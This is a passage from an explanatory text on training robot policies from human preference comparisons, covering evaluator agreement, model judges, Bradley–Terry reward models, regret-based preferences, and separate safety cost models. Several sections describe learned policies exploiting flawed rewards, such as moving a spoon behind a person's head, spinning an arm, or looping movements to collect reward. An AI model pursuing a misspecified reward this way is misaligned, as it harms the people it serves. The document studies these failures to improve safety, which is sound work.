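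Bıyık and colleagues weigh each question's expected information gain against the demands it makes, such as the evaluator's time, and stop asking when no remaining question is worth it. This is sensible for comfort but riskier for safety, because a bit of information about how fast the arm may move through empty air counts as much as a bit about how close it may pass to a glass, even though a mistake about the glass does more damage. A developer who cares about safety would have to give extra weight to questions like the one about the glass.

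Merker and colleagues observe that people who demonstrate a task neglect some aspects of it. Somebody who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup level but forget how close the arm comes to a bystander. The researchers' method detects neglected features from the demonstrations, discards what the demonstrations imply about them, and focuses its comparison questions on them. The robot can also tell the evaluator which feature to watch. In simulation, the method recovered 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions. In a study with 12 people, the researchers told the system which feature had been neglected. Both the choice of questions and the instruction to watch that feature improved the learned reward, and the instruction also made the questions easier to answer.

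But telling people what to watch can also make the learned reward worse. In the simulations, when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the reward improved over the first few focused questions and then declined. People who look only at the distance to the bystander do not reveal how they would weigh it against anything else. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the feature. If a developer asks evaluators to watch only the glass, they will choose the wider path every time, and the policy may learn to make needlessly long detours. Focused questions are a good way to start, but later questions should ask about the whole run.

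### How far evaluators agree

If people disagree about the same clips, a reward model trained on their judgements learns partly from noise. In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked three people to judge 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings. All three chose the same video in 78.5% of pairs from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and in 80.0% of pairs from a simulation matched to a real robot. Three people choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time.

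From these figures, we can also calculate how often two annotators agree. When three annotators split on a two-way choice, one of the three possible pairings still agrees. Two annotators therefore agreed on average in $78.5\% + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 21.5\% \approx 86\%$ of the LIBERO pairs and 87% of the others. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so the annotators were 71% to 73% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

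A third of the pairs were probably easy, because they compared a successful run with a failed one. If the annotators were unanimous on all 67 such pairs in LIBERO, they were unanimous on about 68% of the rest. The harder pairs matter more for safety, because a robot can break a glass on its way to the shelf and still complete the task.

Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. Wang and colleagues told theirs to consider smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force. Annotators asked which of two clips is safer might agree more or less often.

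Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BOT-Scale*, used ratings instead. Eight people rated 800 simulated videos from 1 to 5, with an average *intraclass correlation coefficient* of 0.951 across the ten tasks. This coefficient is the share of the variation in average ratings that comes from real differences between videos:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \tfrac{1}{8}\,(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2)}.$$

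Here $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance between videos, $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining disagreement. Because of the division by 8, 0.951 is the reliability of an average over eight people. The equivalent figure is about 0.88 for an average over three people and 0.71 for one person, so a developer who pays for only one rating per clip gets much noisier data. Eight raters are probably enough, since Xue and colleagues estimate that a ninth would add almost nothing. The coefficient also tends to be higher when the videos differ a lot, and 37% of these showed failures.

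Crowdworkers are cheaper than a trained panel but may pay less attention. For *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,749 comparisons from crowdworkers, who did not know which policy had produced which video and could declare a tie. They also had to explain each choice in writing, which the researchers found made the judgements more accurate. Written reasons take longer, but they are also useful in safety work because they show what a click alone does not, such as whether an evaluator rejected a clip because the arm hit the glass or because it looked slow. Those two reasons call for different training.

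### Why agreement is not validity

Evaluators can all agree and still be wrong. They cannot see force in a video clip, so they will all prefer an arm that moves a wine glass smoothly but squeezes it almost hard enough to crack it over one that stutters a little but holds the glass gently.

Adding evaluators would not remove an error that they all share. We can write person $i$'s rating of a clip as $r_i = q + b + e_i$, where $q$ is the true quality, $b$ is the shared error, and $e_i$ is that person's own error. Averaging over many people brings the mean of the $e_i$ towards zero but leaves $b$ unchanged. The intraclass correlation cannot reveal $b$ either, because a shared error looks like a real difference between clips and may even raise the coefficient.

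Developers can check the validity of evaluators' judgements by adding test clips in which a force sensor or the simulator recorded a hazard, withholding that record from the evaluators, and counting how many of the hazards they catch. The results would show which hazards the evaluators' safe/unsafe labels can cover and which need a sensor.

### What people turn out to want

People's actions can be a poor guide to what they want from a machine. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 students driving in a simulator. The students later returned as passengers in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They did not know that one of the styles was their own. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own and to believe that the style they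 preferred was theirs. There was little correlation between the style they thought was their own and their actual style.

This is a problem for training on demonstrations. A car that copied these students would take more risks than they wanted as passengers. Having them compare drives as passengers revealed this gap, but asking them to describe their own driving would not have. People who steer a robot arm by remote control might likewise pass closer to the glass than they would want the robot to pass on its own, though this is a guess based on how a small group of mostly young students drove.

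Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports on a study in which people who trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car that matched their own driving rather than a more cautious one. The study found no significant difference in this group between how aggressively people drove and how aggressively they wanted the car to drive. Finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than measuring one, but trust may well affect how much distance people ask a machine to keep.

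Much of this research compares styles of driving that are already fairly safe. For *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), which adds questions about single features to comparisons of simulated drives, the researchers first discarded reward functions that, for instance, encouraged the car to crash. They then prepared 7,000 questions from 19 plausible reward functions in 40 traffic situations. Answers to such questions can show how much distance people like to keep from other cars, but are less useful for predicting how people would rank a scrape against a hard stop.

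Exoskeleton users are better placed to judge a movement than people who watch videos, because they feel it. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues tuned six features of the walk, including step length, step duration and pelvis tilt, for six able-bodied users. After each walk, the user compared it with the previous one or stated no preference. The researchers had no ready-made measure of comfort to use instead. Energy use is a common measure in this field, but the exoskeleton does the walking, so the wearer's energy use is a poor measure of their comfort.

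Most of the six users made choices that fitted a measure of dynamic stability, which allows the body to tip into the next step as it does in ordinary walking. One user's choices fitted static stability, where the body stays balanced over its feet. A developer who pooled everyone's answers would train a gait that suits the majority but feels wrong to that user. Users may also miss some problems even when they feel the movement themselves. The device is for people with impaired mobility, some of whom may have less feeling in their legs than the testers did. A strap that rubs may also take an hour to hurt.

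Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, built a simulated benchmark around 37 specific household preferences, such as keeping a mug away from one part of the table or placing it with the handle facing outward. Fifteen people rated the preferences 8.35 out of 10 on average for real-world plausibility. The benchmark automatically checks whether the robot followed a preference stated in words. This is useful when people can say what they want in advance, but comparisons are more useful when they recognise it only after seeing it.

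### How well model judges match people

To compare six policies, Wang and colleagues collected up to 2,000 judgements for each of the 15 possible pairs, or up to 30,000 in total. At half a minute each, 30,000 judgements would take a person 250 hours. The researchers therefore used models as judges, and used people only to check the results.

Eight openly available vision-language models matched the annotators' judgements fairly well. They agreed with the majority of the three annotators on 78.0% to 87.0% of the LIBERO pairs, averaging 82.9%, and on 88.5% to 93.0% of the pairs from the simulation matched to a real robot, averaging about 91%. Any two annotators agreed with each other on about 86% and 87% of the pairs, respectively. When the researchers swapped the order of the two videos, the models made the same choice 91.5% of the time. When the videos were nearly equal, the models tended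 to choose the first one.

The way these judges work is less reassuring for safety. The model writes a description of each video, then compares the two descriptions without looking at the videos again, so it cannot use anything the descriptions left out. Its instructions are to ignore "untouched objects and background elements" unless the robot clearly tries and fails to interact with them. In the cup task, the robot never tries to interact with the glass, so a model that follows these instructions might not mention that the robot's elbow tipped it over. The rule makes sense for Wang and colleagues, who were measuring how well robots carry out tasks, but a safety judge would need nearly the opposite instruction.

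Jangir and colleagues found even closer agreement, with people and a model judge ranking six policies in the same order. But besides the video, their judge had the simulator's record of where the robot and the objects were, which would not be available in a real kitchen.

Ranking policies is also an easier test for a judge than assessing single runs, because random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Preference-based training depends much more on which mistakes the judge makes. If a judge consistently overlooks toppled glasses, the policy learns that toppling them doesn't matter, and more comparisons reinforce this.

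In a harder test, Xue and colleagues compared three publicly released judges, RoboMeter, PRM-SQS and RoboJev, with the average ratings of their eight raters. They also tested their own system, BOTScorer, which looks for particular flaws such as poor grasps, misplaced objects and collisions. The table shows rank correlations within each task, averaged over the ten tasks, where 1 means the same order as the human ratings and 0 means no relation.

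| Judge | All 800 videos | 505 successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMeter | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| PRM-SQS | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| RoboJev | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| BOTScorer | 0.79 | 0.59 |

The three released judges follow people's ratings to some extent when the videos include both successes and failures, but hardly at all among successful runs. Xue and colleagues explain that RoboMeter and RoboJev give nearly all successes similar scores, so their overall correlations mostly reflect the difference between success and failure. This is a serious flaw in a safety judge, because the policy can't learn from it to reach the shelf without breaking the glass unless it scores such a run above one that reaches the shelf but breaks the glass.

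General-purpose models can also miss flaws in successful runs. In one of the paper's examples, three of them, including a version of GPT-6.1, rated a successful run as perfect, while BOTScorer detected poorly controlled force and a badly placed object. A single example can't establish an error rate, but a separate check covered 62 flawed successes and 18 clean ones. BOTScorer classified about 84% of the flawed runs and 83% of the clean ones correctly, and no general-purpose model without extra training matched it on both.

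The results in LIBERO from Wang and colleagues look much better, but part of the gap may come from easy pairs. If their judges agreed with people on all 67 pairs that matched a success with a failure, they agreed on about 74% of the other pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The policies also differed a lot in quality, and some oscillated without making progress, which is easy to spot on video.

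BOTScorer has advantages that a judge in a new kitchen would lack. The researchers trained it on almost 2,000 short video clips in which people had labelled flaws, all from the same simulated benchmark, and its scoring rule takes as input whether each run succeeded. It is less accurate when the appearance of the scene changes. The researchers demonstrated it on only three runs of a physical robot.

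Its scores also don't measure safety, because the penalty for a flaw depends on how often runs with that flaw failed in a reference set of 4,000 runs, not on how much harm the flaw does. In one successful run shown in the paper, the robot knocks over an object unrelated to the task. If accidents like that seldom stop a robot from finishing, the rule penalises them lightly, whether the object is a plastic beaker or a full wine glass. The flaw detector could still be useful for safety if people set the penalties according to the harm.

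Developers who want to use a model judge for safety should test it on successful runs that contain known hazards, and report that result separately from its overall agreement with people. The judge can then screen large numbers of clips for the hazards it reliably detects, while people look at the rest.

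## Turning comparisons into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every step, but an evaluator's answer only says which of two clips was better. The usual way to get from one to the other comes from the 2017 experiments in which Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players. Their system repeats four steps:

1. The policy controls the robot, and the system stores the runs. The policy starts out untrained, so the first runs show little more than flailing.
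2. The system cuts pairs of short clips out of these runs and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, and an average answer took three to five.
3. A small neural network, the reward model, learns to score single steps so that the clips people chose get higher totals.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can. The improved policy produces new runs, and new pairs of clips come from those.

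The steps run in parallel, so the policy keeps training while people make comparisons. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used behavior from the untrained policy, and the rate of new comparisons fell as training went on.

The system chose pairs of clips for people to compare by training three reward models on different samples of the answers and picking the pairs on which their predictions differed most. This is a crude form of active query selection, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found no benefit from it and went back to random pairs.

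### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit the reward model, developers need a formula for how scores lead to choices. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the score of one step and $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the totals over the two clips. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952, puts the chance that a person prefers clip 1 at

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \sigma(R_1 - R_2).$$

In the same way, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The simulated evaluator that compared run A with run B in the cup task also followed this formula.

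If the totals are 2 and 1, the chance is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. This lowers the chance to $0.9 \times 73\% + 0.1 \times 50\%$, or about 71%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the actual answers as probable as possible, by minimising

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\big],$$

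where the sum runs over all the pairs. The weights $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ are $(1, 0)$ if the person chose clip 1, $(0, 1)$ if they chose clip 2, and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for a tie. The system discards the "can't tell" answers. With totals of 2 and 1, an answer for clip 1 adds 0.31 to the loss and an answer for clip 2 adds 1.31. If the totals differ by 10, one mistaken click adds 10 under the plain formula but only about 3 with the 10% assumption, so a few slips do less damage to the scores.

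Comparisons don't fully determine the reward. The two clips in a pair have the same length, so adding a constant to every step's score changes both totals equally and doesn't affect the predicted choice. But it can change which policy is best. With a reward of −1 per step, the ten-second and twelve-second runs of the cup task scored about −500 and −600. If we add 2 to every step, they score about +500 and +600, so the slower run scores higher and the best policy never puts the cup down. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and suspect that it partly explains why researchers often give every run the same length. Christiano and colleagues also did this, but their stated reason was that ending a run early, such as when a robot falls over, reveals information about the task. For the cup task, a developer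 could make every run last a minute, even if the cup reaches the shelf sooner.

The size of a harm is also hard to recover from comparisons. In the earlier example, a quick run with the glass intact was worth 6, a careful run 5, and a quick run that toppled the glass 3. With these values, the quick route is worth taking if it topples the glass less than a third of the time. If toppling the glass subtracted 100 instead of 3, the risk would have to be below 1%. But evaluators who make no mistakes would rank the three runs in the same order in both cases. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that noise-free choices between outcomes cannot show whether a gamble is worth taking.

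Evaluators sometimes make mistakes, and the Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a difference from how often they do, so its estimate depends on what it assumes about mistakes. Suppose people pick the intact glass in 95% of comparisons. The plain formula puts the difference at about 3. But if 10% of answers are random, 95% is the highest rate possible, so the same data fit any very large difference. This is a good reason to give safety violations their own cost and limit rather than rely on the reward alone to keep accidents rare.

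### What the 2017 experiments found

The researchers first tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward or an arm reach a target. With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies came close to those trained on the true reward, though training was less steady. Human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as those of a simulated evaluator that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On a task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than the simulated evaluator's, apparently because the researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. But the researchers did only one training run with human answers per task, and on two tasks one of them gave the answers.

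The method also worked for behaviour that had no ready-made reward. One example is the backflip described earlier, which took about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI. In another, the researchers used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg.

The results were weaker on seven Atari games, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. The policy improved a lot at most games but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on comparisons beat ordinary reinforcement learning with the same algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

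Ibarz and colleagues later found that comparisons alone led to no progress in two other games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. People can only reward what the policy already does some of the time, and an untrained policy almost never does anything useful in these games. Starting from human demonstrations helped, and typically halved the human time needed across their experiments. VLAs already start from demonstrations, so this obstacle is smaller for them.

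Feedback also had to continue throughout training. When the simulated evaluator answered questions only at the start, some policies behaved oddly. In Pong, a policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model was trained only on the early policy's clumsy play, so it captured only part of what mattered once the policy improved.

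*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) dates the method's extension to large language models to papers from 2019 to 2022. OpenAI and DeepMind (2017) both presented the method as safety research, arguing that getting a goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour, but the experiments measured skill. For one robot, the researchers told contractors only that it should move to the right as fast as possible. They did not count damage in any task, and they had removed the penalty for large torques.

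### Which moment earned the judgement

The reward model has to work out a score for each step from an evaluator's judgment of the whole clip, which is called the *credit assignment* problem. Suppose a five-step clip is worth −3 because the robot's elbow topples a glass in the third step. The scores $(0, 0, -3, 0, 0)$ and $(-0.6, -0.6, -0.6, -0.6, -0.6)$ fit the evaluator's answer equally well, because the formula uses only the total.

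A single comparison doesn't reveal which steps in a clip people liked or disliked. If the reward model gave the chosen clip a 73% chance of being preferred, the loss pushes the score of every step in that clip up by the same amount, in proportion to the remaining 27%, and pushes every step in the other clip down equally. Steps within a clip end up with different scores only because the network has to score similar steps similarly wherever they occur. Reaching for the cup happens in both winning and losing clips, so the pushes on its score roughly cancel. Sweeping the elbow out happens mostly in losing clips, so its score falls. This works if the clips are varied enough. If the elbow only ever sweeps out when the gripper is also moving fast, the reward model can't learn from the comparisons whether people dislike the sweep or the speed.

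Asking about single frames would avoid the problem, but Christiano and colleagues found that it worked much worse. In tests with simulated answers, the system would have needed many more single-frame comparisons to match the results with clips. With human evaluators, longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Very short clips saved little time because people needed a moment to work out what was happening. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which this no longer took up most of the evaluation time, which is a sensible rule for other tasks too.

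Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, take a different approach and never ask the network about single steps when training the policy. Their network learns from comparisons as usual. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded clips, with a weight on each clip of

$$w = e^{A/\lambda},$$

where $A$ is the clip's total score and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the policy favours the best clips. With $\lambda = 1$, a clip with a total of 2 counts 2.7 times as much as a clip with a total of 1. The researchers set $\lambda$ so that, in effect, about 10% of the clips contributed to training on the arm tasks.

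On ten tasks with a simulated robot arm, they compared this with a version that weights each step by its own score. With 500 comparisons, the policies trained on whole clips succeeded 78% of the time, and those trained on single steps 63% to 67%, depending on the type of network. With 50 comparisons, the figures were about 51% and 40% to 44%. In both cases, a well-trained policy supplied the answers in place of a person. The researchers also had ten people each make 50 comparisons on each of two tasks. On the door-opening task, the better version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time and the best competing method 77%. On the button-pressing task, the difference was too small to mean much.

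PAWS gives every step in a clip the same weight, which Taranovic and colleagues say is less suitable for clips that mix good and bad actions. Their clips came from four policies of different skill, so most were fairly good or fairly bad throughout. In an accident, though, an arm may move smoothly for most of the clip and brush the glass for a fifth of a second. If the clip still gets a high total, the policy learns to copy the brush too. Safety training would benefit from also recording when things went wrong, for example through a takeover or an evaluator who marks the moment on the video.

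### Summed reward or regret

Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model on the assumption that people compare clips by adding up the good and bad things that happen in each. Knox and colleagues argue that people also judge how good the decisions were. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before it crashes. In the other, the car starts out about to crash and escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains damage, so it has the lower total, but most people would probably prefer it.

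They suggest replacing the total with *regret*, which measures how far the actions fell short of the best available ones:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the expected total future reward from state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^*(s, a)$ is the same quantity when action $a$ is taken first. Every action except the best one adds to the regret. If each action always has the same effect in a given state, the regret of a clip is the value at the start minus the sum of the reward during the clip and the value at the end.

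Suppose a robot arm starts in a position worth 6 and rushes at a glass. The clip ends when the arm can no longer stop, in a position worth 3. The arm hasn't hit the glass yet, so the total reward is 0, but the regret is $6 - (0 + 3) = 3$. In another clip, the arm starts too close to avoid the glass, but it swerves and only brushes it. The brush gives a reward of $-1$ and leaves the arm in a position worth 6, so the starting position was worth 5 and the regret is $5 - (-1 + 6) = 0$. People would prefer the second clip 27% of the time if they judged by total reward and 95% of the time if they judged by regret.

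To see which formula fits real choices better, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a simple game in which a van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. After excluding people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean the formulas gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 54% and 57%, so neither predicts individual choices well. Regret still led to near-optimal policies more often when training used small sets of comparisons, though both formulas produced such policies with large sets.

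Regret is attractive for safety because it can be high even when a dangerous movement happened to end well. An arm that races past a glass with a centimetre to spare has high regret if a small error would have broken the glass. But the formula assumes that evaluators can recognise the best action, and Knox and colleagues note that this is less true where people have less expertise. Most people can tell that a car should not drive at a wall, but far fewer know whether a robot arm could have reached the shelf without swinging its elbow out. *SP3O*, a 2026 method, uses a formula between the two, which still accounts for what happens after the clip but assumes less knowledge of how the world responds to actions.

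Training on summed reward can work even if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. In that case the "reward" model learns $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best action in every state and negative for all others. A policy that maximises the sum of these numbers picks the best action every time, so mistaking them for rewards does no harm if the learned numbers are exact. If they contain errors, the scores for a series of movements that ends where it began may add up to more than zero, and the robot can then collect reward forever by repeating those movements.

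*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes both formulas as mainstream. The regret formula also lets developers train a policy on comparisons without a reward model, and some researchers now train VLAs directly on comparisons.

Developers can also change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that people trained in either formula followed it closely. On a new task, however, they no longer followed one of the formulas, perhaps because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller effect, which was significant for only some formulas and settings.

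The instructions in the 2017 experiments favoured summed reward. They told contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and added, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." An evaluator who follows this literally has no reason to object to an arm that is about to hit a glass when the clip ends. Asking which clip shows the robot acting more carefully would be better for safety.

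### Rewards that learn the wrong feature

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still train a bad policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) showed this on three simulated robot tasks, using more than 52,000 comparisons for each. The preference labels came from the true reward, so human error did not cause the failures.

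| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot almost always approached the person's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon closer to the mouth also meant moving it further back. Two rules therefore fit these runs equally well, that the spoon should be close to the mouth and that it should be as far back as possible. The reward model learned the second rule, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement coincided with success slightly more often than not, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it.

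In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one (277 against 124 in the feeding task), so the poor policies were the fault of the reward model rather than of reinforcement learning. The model's high accuracy on new pairs is misleading because those pairs came from the same kinds of runs as the training data. None of them showed a spoon behind somebody's head. With no examples to correct it, the reward model predicted a high score for that position, so the policy moved the spoon there. Agreement with evaluators alone therefore does not show that a reward model is safe to train on.

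When the reward model's inputs left out the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though its own inputs also left out the food. So the reward model may need information that the policy does not. In the cup task, a reward model that receives only the positions of the arm and the cup cannot learn to reward protecting the glass, even if every evaluator sees the glass clearly.

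The obvious remedies did not work well. Larger networks did not reliably help, and a penalty for moving away from familiar situations made the results worse. Tien and colleagues also collected new comparisons from the latest policy over 50 rounds, but the policy still performed poorly. In Pong, by contrast, continued feedback prevented the odd behaviour, so fresh comparisons are worth having but don't guarantee a good reward.

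Choosing the reward model's inputs carefully worked better. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, where the trouble came from an input that the reward model needed. Performance on the itch task improved much more when the reward model received a direct signal for whether the robot had scratched the itch. The low-level data already contained this information, but the network hadn't learned to extract it. By analogy, a developer who cares about the glass should probably give the reward model a direct signal for contact with it.

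### Training a new policy on an old reward

A developer may want to reuse a learned reward, for example to train a larger model. But a policy that behaves well does not prove that its reward model is sound, because the two developed together. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this by freezing the finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch.

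One experiment used a simulated two-legged running robot and 2,000 comparisons with simulated answers. When the original policy got more practice between rounds of questions, it ran better, but new policies trained on the frozen reward ran worse. The likely reason is that a skilled policy produces mostly good clips. With 8 million steps of practice, nearly all the comparisons were between two good runs, so the reward model learned little about how to get from bad running to good running, which a new policy needs because it starts out bad. The effect did not appear in a small grid world, so it may depend on the task.

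Another of their experiments used a grid with two rooms, where the policy earned reward for staying in one of them. The original policy rarely visited the other room, so the reward model's scores there were largely arbitrary, and some were very high. With a single reward model, many of the new policies did much worse than the originals, and some earned almost nothing. With the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The five models made different errors in the unfamiliar room, so averaging their scores removed the extremes.

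A reward model trained only on recent comparisons could easily lose its examples of rare accidents. As a kitchen robot's policy improves, it topples fewer glasses, so the new comparisons contain fewer examples of what to avoid. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that the reward model would keep up with the policy. A developer who did this with the robot would throw away the early clips, which show the most broken glass. It would be safer to keep those clips, and to test the reward model by freezing it, training a new policy on it in simulation, and counting the glasses that policy breaks.

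## Turning safety judgements into a limit

A reward learned from overall preferences lets other gains, such as speed, offset accidents. In the earlier cup example, the quick route was worth taking if it toppled the glass less than a third of the time. If the developer wants a faster robot and adds a point to every quick run, that threshold rises to two thirds. The best policy may now carry twice the risk, even though the developer only meant to reward speed.

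A bigger penalty for toppling the glass would fix this, but the right penalty depends on the rest of the reward, so the developer would have to find a new penalty each time the reward changed. A safety limit stays the same however much reward the model gets for saving a second.

To enforce a limit, developers need a score that measures only safety. They can get one by asking evaluators to judge separately which clip in each pair shows the task done better and which shows it done more safely. Evaluators then don't have to decide how much time saved would make up for a broken object.

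### A reward model and a cost model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known version of this idea and was developed for text models. People judge a chatbot's answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harmlessness judgements train a *cost model*, a second network that predicts how harmful an answer is. The chatbot is then trained to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit.

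The cost model uses the Bradley–Terry formula with the sign reversed, so that a lower cost makes an answer more likely to win. People also label each answer safe or unsafe, which gives the cost model a fixed reference point. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, explain how such a label fits into the same formula. It works like a comparison with an imaginary run that sits exactly on the limit. If we call the cost of that run 0, then

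$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma(-\hat C),$$

where $\hat C$ is the learned cost of the whole run. A run with a learned cost of 2 has an 88% chance of an "unsafe" label.

A separate cost model may matter more for robots than for chatbots. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on real human judgements from the *Safe RLHF* data and used another model to judge the results. In 60.7% of comparisons, the judge found answers from the model trained on helpfulness alone more harmless than the starting model's. With a cost model, the figure was 76.5%. The researchers explain that helpful answers also tend to be harmless, whereas a robot that moves faster tends to hit more things. A robot trained only to do its task well would therefore gain less safety as a side effect.

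### Finding the unsafe steps

A cost model for movement has the same credit assignment problem as a reward model, because an "unsafe" label on a run doesn't show which steps were unsafe. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) propose a simple solution called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). They assume the developer already has a task reward, such as travel time for a car, and knows the safety limit. The cost is missing because it is hard to write down everything that makes a lane change dangerous.

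The evaluator watches a whole run, then labels it segment by segment. A segment is unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. This rule leaves less room for inconsistent answers than asking how bad the segment was overall.

If each step has its own probability of being safe, the probability that a whole segment is safe is the product of these. But the product shrinks quickly. A hundred steps that are each 95% likely to be safe give a safe segment only 0.6% of the time, and such tiny numbers make training unstable. RLSF therefore copies the segment's label onto every step in it and trains an ordinary classifier on single steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a step is

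$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where the two counts are how often that step appeared in safe and unsafe segments. The step costs 1 if this estimate is below one half and 0 otherwise.

An unsafe step appears only in unsafe segments, so the cost model always assigns it a cost of 1. A harmless step can also get a cost of 1 if most of the segments it appears in are unsafe. Suppose the arm breaks the glass in 60% of runs and each label covers a whole run. Reaching for the cup happens in every run, so its estimated probability of being safe is 0.4, and the cost model treats reaching as unsafe. Shorter segments make this mistake less common, but only labels on single steps rule it out.

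Chirra and colleagues prove that the mistake is on the cautious side, since a policy within the limit under the learned cost is also within it under the true cost. The proof assumes that the feedback covers every kind of step and that the labels are correct. An evaluator who cannot see the elbow hit the glass will label that segment safe, and the guarantee will no longer hold.

RLSF also reduces the number of runs that people have to watch. It sorts the robot's states into coarse groups and shows the evaluator a run only if it contains enough states from groups that no earlier labelled run had visited. Fewer runs qualify as the policy stabilises, so the number of queries falls without a preset schedule. In a test with about 2,000 queries, this worked better than choosing runs at random or choosing the ones the classifier was least sure about. However, coarse groups can hide differences that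 matter for safety. If passing the glass at two centimetres and passing it at five centimetres are in the same group, the evaluator may see only one of them.

The researchers tested RLSF on 11 simulated benchmark tasks. In seven, it earned about 80% or more of the reward of the best policy trained on the true cost. In one task, a simple wheeled robot drives past obstacles to a goal, with a cost limit of 40. RLSF averaged a cost of 35.1 and a reward of 24.7, while training on the true cost gave 34.2 and 26.2. However, every label came from a script that knew the true cost.

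One label per run was enough in seven of the tasks, but the four with small obstacles needed a label for every step because contact with an obstacle was so brief. The driving simulations did too, because the untrained policy was so dangerous that every longer segment would have been unsafe. The cup task resembles these harder cases. At 50 steps a second, nobody could label each step by hand, so a developer would need a sensor, a simulator, or an evaluator who marks the unsafe moment on the video.

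The researchers used a cost model trained with the wheeled robot to train a four-legged one without any new labels, which is encouraging for anyone who plans to replace a robot. The new robot's average cost on the goal task was 37.3, compared with 40.9 when training used the true cost. This worked because they had left the robot's own readings, such as its acceleration, out of the cost model's inputs. A cost model for the cup task could likewise focus on the objects and the contacts between them, though it would still need some information about the arm to detect the elbow hitting something.

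### When nobody knows the limit

Chirra and colleagues assume a known limit, but evaluators often cannot state one. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) give the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. This may be acceptable at low speed but not at high speed in bad weather, so no fixed number of seconds outside the lane is the right limit. A person who watches the drive can still say whether it was acceptable.

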